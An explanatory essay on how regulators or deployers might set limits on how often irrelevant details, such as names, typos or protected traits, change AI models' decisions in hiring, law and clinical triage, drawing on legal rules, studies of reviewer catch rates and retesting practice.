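US employment law has a numerical test for unequal outcomes. Under guidelines that federal agencies adopted in 1978, officials generally treat a hiring procedure as having an adverse impact if one group's selection rate is less than four fifths of the highest rate for any group. If an employer hires 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women who apply, the women's rate divided by the men's is 35% ÷ 50%, or 0.70, below the limit of 0.80.

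The rule is only a guide. A smaller gap can count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if few people applied. An employer can also defend a procedure by showing that the job requires it. Since 2023, New York City has required employers who use automated hiring tools to publish such ratios every year, but it sets no minimum.

The rule compares totals, so it can't detect changes in individual decisions that cancel out. Suppose an employer runs 1,000 applications through a model twice, once with a name associated with white people and once with a name associated with Black people.

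| Model's decision | Applications |
|---|---|
| Accepted with both names | 400 |
| Accepted only with the white-associated name | 100 |
| Accepted only with the Black-associated name | 100 |
| Rejected with both names | 400 |

The model accepts 500 applications with each kind of name, so the ratio is 1. But changing the name reverses the decision for 200 applicants, a flip rate of 20%.

The rule can also miss flips that mostly go one way. With the 8.5-point approval gap from the mortgage experiment, a lender that approved 90% of applications labelled white would approve 81.5% of those labelled Black. The ratio of 0.91 would pass, although the lender would refuse 18.5% of applications labelled Black and only 10% of those labelled white. The guidelines don't govern lending, but a bank that borrowed the test could mistake a pass for proof of equal treatment.

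In actual hiring, a low ratio doesn't prove that the model used race or sex either, because the groups of applicants may differ in experience or qualifications. Counterfactual pairs rule out that explanation, but they cannot show whether a requirement applied to everyone excludes more of one group, so an employer needs both tests.

Balanced totals don't excuse discrimination against individuals. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed a written test for promotion. The state then promoted a larger share of the Black candidates than of the white candidates, and argued that this excused the test's effect. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the law protects each employee, not just the group. The same reasoning would make it hard for an employer to defend one race-based rejection by pointing to another in the opposite direction, though the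 case did not involve decisions that change at random.

### Must courts decide like cases alike?

Judges and lawyers have guidance on using AI, but it sets no tests for the models. In England and Wales, judicial guidance updated in October 2025 makes judges personally responsible for anything issued in their name. It warns that the quality of an answer depends partly on the prompt, and advises against using AI for legal analysis. Interim guidance for US federal courts, from July 2025, cautions judges against delegating decisions to AI. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, advises lawyers to check a model's output as thoroughly as the tool and the task require. The opinion doesn't bind American lawyers, who must instead follow their state's rules of professional conduct.

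Checking the output is a good way to find an invented case or a misquoted statute, but it wouldn't reveal that a model favours the party listed second. These documents don't specifically require anyone to test for this by rerunning the question with the parties reversed.

The duty to decide like cases alike is much older than guidance on AI, but it is weaker than it sounds. Precedent binds lower courts to a higher court's rulings on points of law, but it doesn't guarantee the same result when two judges weigh similar evidence. In 2018 the UK Supreme Court held in *Gallaher* that equal treatment is not a separate rule of English administrative law, so inconsistency matters mainly as a sign that a public body acted irrationally. American courts expect a federal agency to treat similar cases similarly or give a good reason for the difference. EU law is stricter because equal treatment is a general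 principle and any departure from it needs an objective justification.

If an agency's model refused a benefits claim but consistently approved the same file with its paragraphs reordered, the claimant could make a strong argument under any of these rules, because no legitimate purpose would explain the difference. But she would need access to the same version of the model to prove the difference, and the rules on consistency don't automatically give her that access.

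## What threshold could a regulator or deployer set?

No existing rule sets a maximum flip rate, so a regulator or deployer would have to choose one. It could require that irrelevant details not change the model's answers detectably more often than repeating the same prompt does, that the model perform no worse than qualified people, that protected traits have almost no effect on its answers, or that expected harm stay below a set limit. A model that meets one of these requirements can still fail another.

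### No detectable excess over the repeat baseline

This limit requires no reference answers and no decision about how much harm is acceptable. Basu and Chakraborty use a version of it, treating a flip rate significantly above the 5% they measured for trivial edits as a sign that a model relies on the irrelevant feature.

The limit's main weakness is that it favours developers who test few cases or submit erratic models, because a poor test detects nothing. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran each of 16 invented patient cases ten times without changing anything. Their main model's decisions differed in 8.7% of pairs of runs, and the rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7% across six models.

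A real effect can easily be missed amid that much variation, because the excess flip rate is only the square of the shift in probability. Suppose a patient's race lowers the chance of a recommendation by five percentage points in every case. The excess flip rate is then 0.25 percentage points, and detecting it against a baseline of 8.7% would take about 200,000 cases. Checking whether the changed decisions mostly go against one group would take about 280. Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend this kind of directional test, although it can miss effects that cancel out across cases.

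A regulator could instead make the deployer show that the excess is below a stated margin, so that a test with too few cases fails. But someone has to choose the margin, and published proposals offer little help. *RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) proposes a 5% limit on flip rates for clinical prediction programs, with a verdict of pass, fail or inconclusive, and describes its default limits as grounded in earlier literature. In a clinic that answers 100,000 messages a year, 5% would be 5,000 changed answers, and whether that is tolerable would depend on how many of the changes were harmful.

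### No worse than qualified people

A regulator or deployer could require only that irrelevant details affect the model no more than they affect the doctors, lawyers or clerks it would assist or replace. A limit stricter than those people could meet might keep a worse service in place if they would otherwise do the work.

The main weakness is that the limit allows a model to have the same faults as people. If doctors refer Black women for heart procedures less often than other patients with the same symptoms, an equally biased model would pass.

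The comparison is also imprecise when harms are rare. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* compared hospital records for patients with acute poisoning. Two of 256 records by physicians scored high for potential harm, as did five of 256 by ChatGPT and eight of 256 by DeepSeek. Both models look worse than the physicians, but the difference between two and five could easily be chance. The regulator would have to decide whether a model passes on such uncertain evidence.

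### A near-zero limit for protected traits

A loan refusal that depends on the applicant's race wrongs that applicant even if the model is accurate overall. This is an argument for a much stricter limit on answer changes caused by traits such as race, religion and, in most decisions, sex.

The main weakness of a zero threshold is that no test can show an effect of exactly zero, and a model would violate a literal ban on flips through ordinary variation alone. With a baseline flip rate of 8.7%, a test of 3,000 counterfactual pairs would record about 260 flips even if race had no effect. The limit therefore has to apply to the effect left after accounting for that variation, such as the net share of decisions that move against a group. Estimating that share to within half a percentage point would take about 13,000 pairs. A deployer can reduce the number of pairs needed by first making the model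 more consistent. In *Instability Floors*, taking a majority vote over five runs removed 39% of the main model's disagreement with itself.

A limit that covers only a list of protected traits can also miss other traits that change decisions. *Same Facts, Different Updates* (2026) tested how models allocate medical resources between two people. Sex and veteran status changed almost no decisions, but GPT-5-mini had a flip rate of 81% for caregiver status and 64% for wealth. Some people would defend giving priority to a caregiver, but priority based on wealth is much harder to defend, and a limit that covered only sex would have missed the wealth effect.

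### A ceiling on expected harm

Regulators of dangerous machinery often start from the consequences of failure. Rabanser and colleagues cite a US aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. A clinic could likewise decide how many harmful errors it would tolerate in a year, then calculate the harmful flip rate that would produce that number.

Suppose the clinic handles N messages a year, h is the harmful flip rate, and m is the share of harmful errors that reviewers miss. The model's drafts will contain N × h harmful errors, of which N × h × m reach patients. If the clinic tolerates at most H of these, then:

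h ≤ H ÷ (N × m)

A hypothetical clinic handles 100,000 messages a year. Its reviewers catch 80% of harmful errors, and it tolerates 50 a year reaching patients. The highest acceptable rate of harmful flips is therefore 50 ÷ (100,000 × 0.2), or 0.25%. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a model is within this limit takes about 3 ÷ 0.0025 = 1,200 independent cases with no harmful flips. The limit falls quickly if reviewers catch fewer errors.

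| Harmful errors that reviewers catch | Highest tolerable harmful flip rate | Cases needed with no harmful flips |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 300 |
| 80% | 0.25% | 1,200 |
| 65% | 0.14% | 2,100 |
| 50% | 0.10% | 3,000 |
| 35% | 0.08% | 3,900 |
| No review | 0.05% | 6,000 |

These rates apply to all messages. If only a fifth of messages contained typos and nothing else varied, the limit among misspelt messages would be 1.25%. The 50 errors include only those caused by irrelevant details, so the clinic needs a separate limit for the model's other mistakes.

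Many good systems would fail a test this small. A system with a true harmful flip rate of 0.1%, well within the limit, has only a 30% chance of completing 1,200 cases without a harmful flip. A larger test can allow a few harmful flips, but the tester should set its size in advance. Otherwise a developer could keep adding cases until the result looked good.

This method has the advantage of tying the limit to injuries. Its main weakness is its reliance on two contestable numbers, the tolerated harm and the share of errors that reviewers miss. The limit also doesn't depend on who gets hurt, so all 50 errors could fall on patients who write poor English. Some harmful errors are also more serious than others, and *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) recommends setting a separate, tighter ceiling for serious harm before running the test.

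### How many errors do reviewers catch?

The 80% in the example may be optimistic. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, then saw an AI assistant's answer with citations. When a physician had been right and the assistant was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 64.6% of the time.

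That figure leaves out the cases where the physician was wrong too. The published counts imply that the assistant was wrong in 92 decisions, and the physician's final answer was right in 31 of them, or 34%. If physicians caught errors at that rate, the clinic's limit would fall to about 0.08%. Citations made wrong advice more persuasive. Physicians who thought a source supported the wrong answer kept their own right answer in eight of 23 decisions, compared with 23 of 25 when they saw no support. The assistant still raised physicians' overall accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%, so a tool can help on average even when its users miss most of its errors.

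Training physicians doesn't solve the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training diagnosed six invented cases with optional advice from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. Their top diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the others. If both groups did equally well on the other three cases, the physicians given flawed advice got about 62% of the cases with errors right. Some may never have seen the errors, since only about 70% of participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician.

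Catch rates vary widely with the kind of error:

- **Missing information:** Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, cite a study in which clinicians who had the source document found 50.4% of the omissions in clinical notes.
- **Speech-recognition errors:** According to *For the record*, human review cut clinically significant errors in notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, a reduction of about 88%.
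- **Misread pathology slides:** In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), an image model was wrong in 120 observations, and 12 met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting its error.

A garbled word is easy to notice, and a pathologist can check it against the slide. But a calmly worded reply that recommends home care looks much the same whether or not typos produced it, so reviewers may catch harmful flips at a rate closer to the lower figures. None of these studies measured that rate.

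Reviewers also miss more of the model's errors if they tend to get the same cases wrong. Amoei and colleagues give an invented audit in which only the clinician is wrong in 8% of cases, only the model in 6%, and both in 1.5%. The clinician, working alone, is therefore right in 80% of the cases the model gets wrong, compared with 90.5% if their errors were independent. In the illustrative clinic, this overlap would cut the tolerable harmful flip rate from about 0.53% to 0.25%.

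Amoei and colleagues suggest, for example, rejecting a model if it and the clinician are both wrong on the same case more than 1.2 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. They don't derive the 1.2 from any amount of harm. The limit is also hard to meet, because even a model whose errors are independent of the clinician's would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000.

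Automatic checkers could catch some of the errors people miss. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), a rule-based program caught 71% of planted faults, a majority vote of language models caught 87%, and the two together caught 97%. Real errors may be harder to separate from acceptable work. When Fox and colleagues ran one checker on real notes instead of test notes, its false alarms rose from 2.7% to 22.4%, although some of the flags counted as false may have been correct.

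A deployer can measure its own reviewers by planting wrong drafts among the real ones and intercepting any the reviewers approve. If the reviewers catch 80 of 100, their true catch rate could plausibly be between 71% and 87%. A cautious clinic would use 71%, which lowers its limit to 0.17%.

### Can a developer pass without improving the model?

Developers can train a model on any perturbations they know about, but the gains often don't carry over to new data. The model might therefore pass a published test and still change its advice when patients make typos that the test didn't include. Rabanser and colleagues warn that optimising for reliability scores could create a false sense of security, and they favour benchmarks that generate new variations. A regulator could publish the kinds of perturbation it uses but withhold the cases and exact wordings.

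A regulator or deployer should also limit the number of attempts. A system with a harmful flip rate of exactly 0.25% has about a 5% chance of passing the 1,200-case test. If the developer can try ten times with fresh cases, the system has about a 40% chance of passing at least once.

A model that always says "see a doctor" would pass every time, because its advice never changes. It would also be useless for triage.

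A stability limit therefore needs to be combined with at least two other requirements. The first is a minimum accuracy, with separate limits on missed emergencies and needless referrals. The second is a minimum response to relevant changes. For example, if a patient with a rash adds that she can't breathe, the advice should change from an appointment to emergency care. The model that always says "see a doctor" would fail both requirements.

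### What does refusing a system cost?

Rejecting a model can also hurt people. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) found that clinicians with an AI tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 12.7% fewer treatment errors than those without it. But fewer errors may not mean healthier patients. The later randomised trial by Agweyu and colleagues found similar rates of treatment failure in both groups and no evidence of a difference in the correct use of antibiotics.

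The harm from refusing a model depends on what patients would get instead. Suppose late replies now harm 120 patients a year, and a model would reduce that to 30 but harm 50 others through its own errors. Refusing the model would mean 40 more patients harmed each year. A regulator could reasonably accept a higher limit in that clinic than in one where a nurse already answers every message within an hour. It should be less willing to relax the limit on protected traits, because a benefit to most patients doesn't excuse worse treatment of one group.

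### Matching the use to the result

There are usually options between full deployment and none. Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability requirements should rise with a system's autonomy, since a system that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may still be a useful assistant. The table applies this principle to the illustrative clinic, assuming the model has met the limits on accuracy and relevant changes.

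| What the test shows | Decision |
|---|---|
| The harmful flip rate is below 0.25%, and reviewers catch at least 80% of harmful errors | The model drafts replies and a clinician approves each one |
| The rate is too high overall but low enough for some kinds of message, such as repeat prescriptions | Restricted use for those messages, with review |
| The rate is too high, but running several versions of each message exposes most harmful flips | Automatic referral of unstable cases to a clinician, if the whole system then passes a new test |
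| The rate remains too high, or decisions still move against a protected group | No deployment for this task |

Review can't rescue a model that breaks the limit on protected traits, because a reviewer sees only one version of each file.

The model could answer patients without review only if its harmful flip rate were below 0.05%. In Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), the family physician Tim Burdick does not foresee a time when replies can go out without a clinician editing them first. But review takes time, and his co-author Preum warns that doctors could end up "playing AI janitor".

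Amoei and colleagues want clinicians to record their own judgement before they see the model's, and a second, independent clinician to settle disagreements. This keeps the reviewer's judgement independent but loses much of the time the model saves, so a clinic might reserve it for urgent or ambiguous messages.

### When should the deployer test again?

A pass applies only to the system as tested. Amoei and colleagues would require a new audit after any material change of version or any safety signal, such as a serious incident. They would also give named people the power to pause the tool. A new prompt, temperature setting or message template should count as a material change, because each can alter the flip rate even if the model stays the same.

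Cut-offs also transfer badly between models. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) studied programs that decide when to offer a user help. The cut-off that kept false alarms at 2% varied more than threefold across six models. A clinic that refers messages when the model's answers disagree by more than a set amount should therefore recalibrate that amount whenever it changes models.

The deployer should also retest the system at regular intervals and whenever it starts serving a new group of patients. It should retest its reviewers too. If their catch rate fell from 80% to 65% as they came to trust the model, the limit would drop from 0.25% to 0.14%, and the original 1,200 cases would no longer be enough to show that the system met it.
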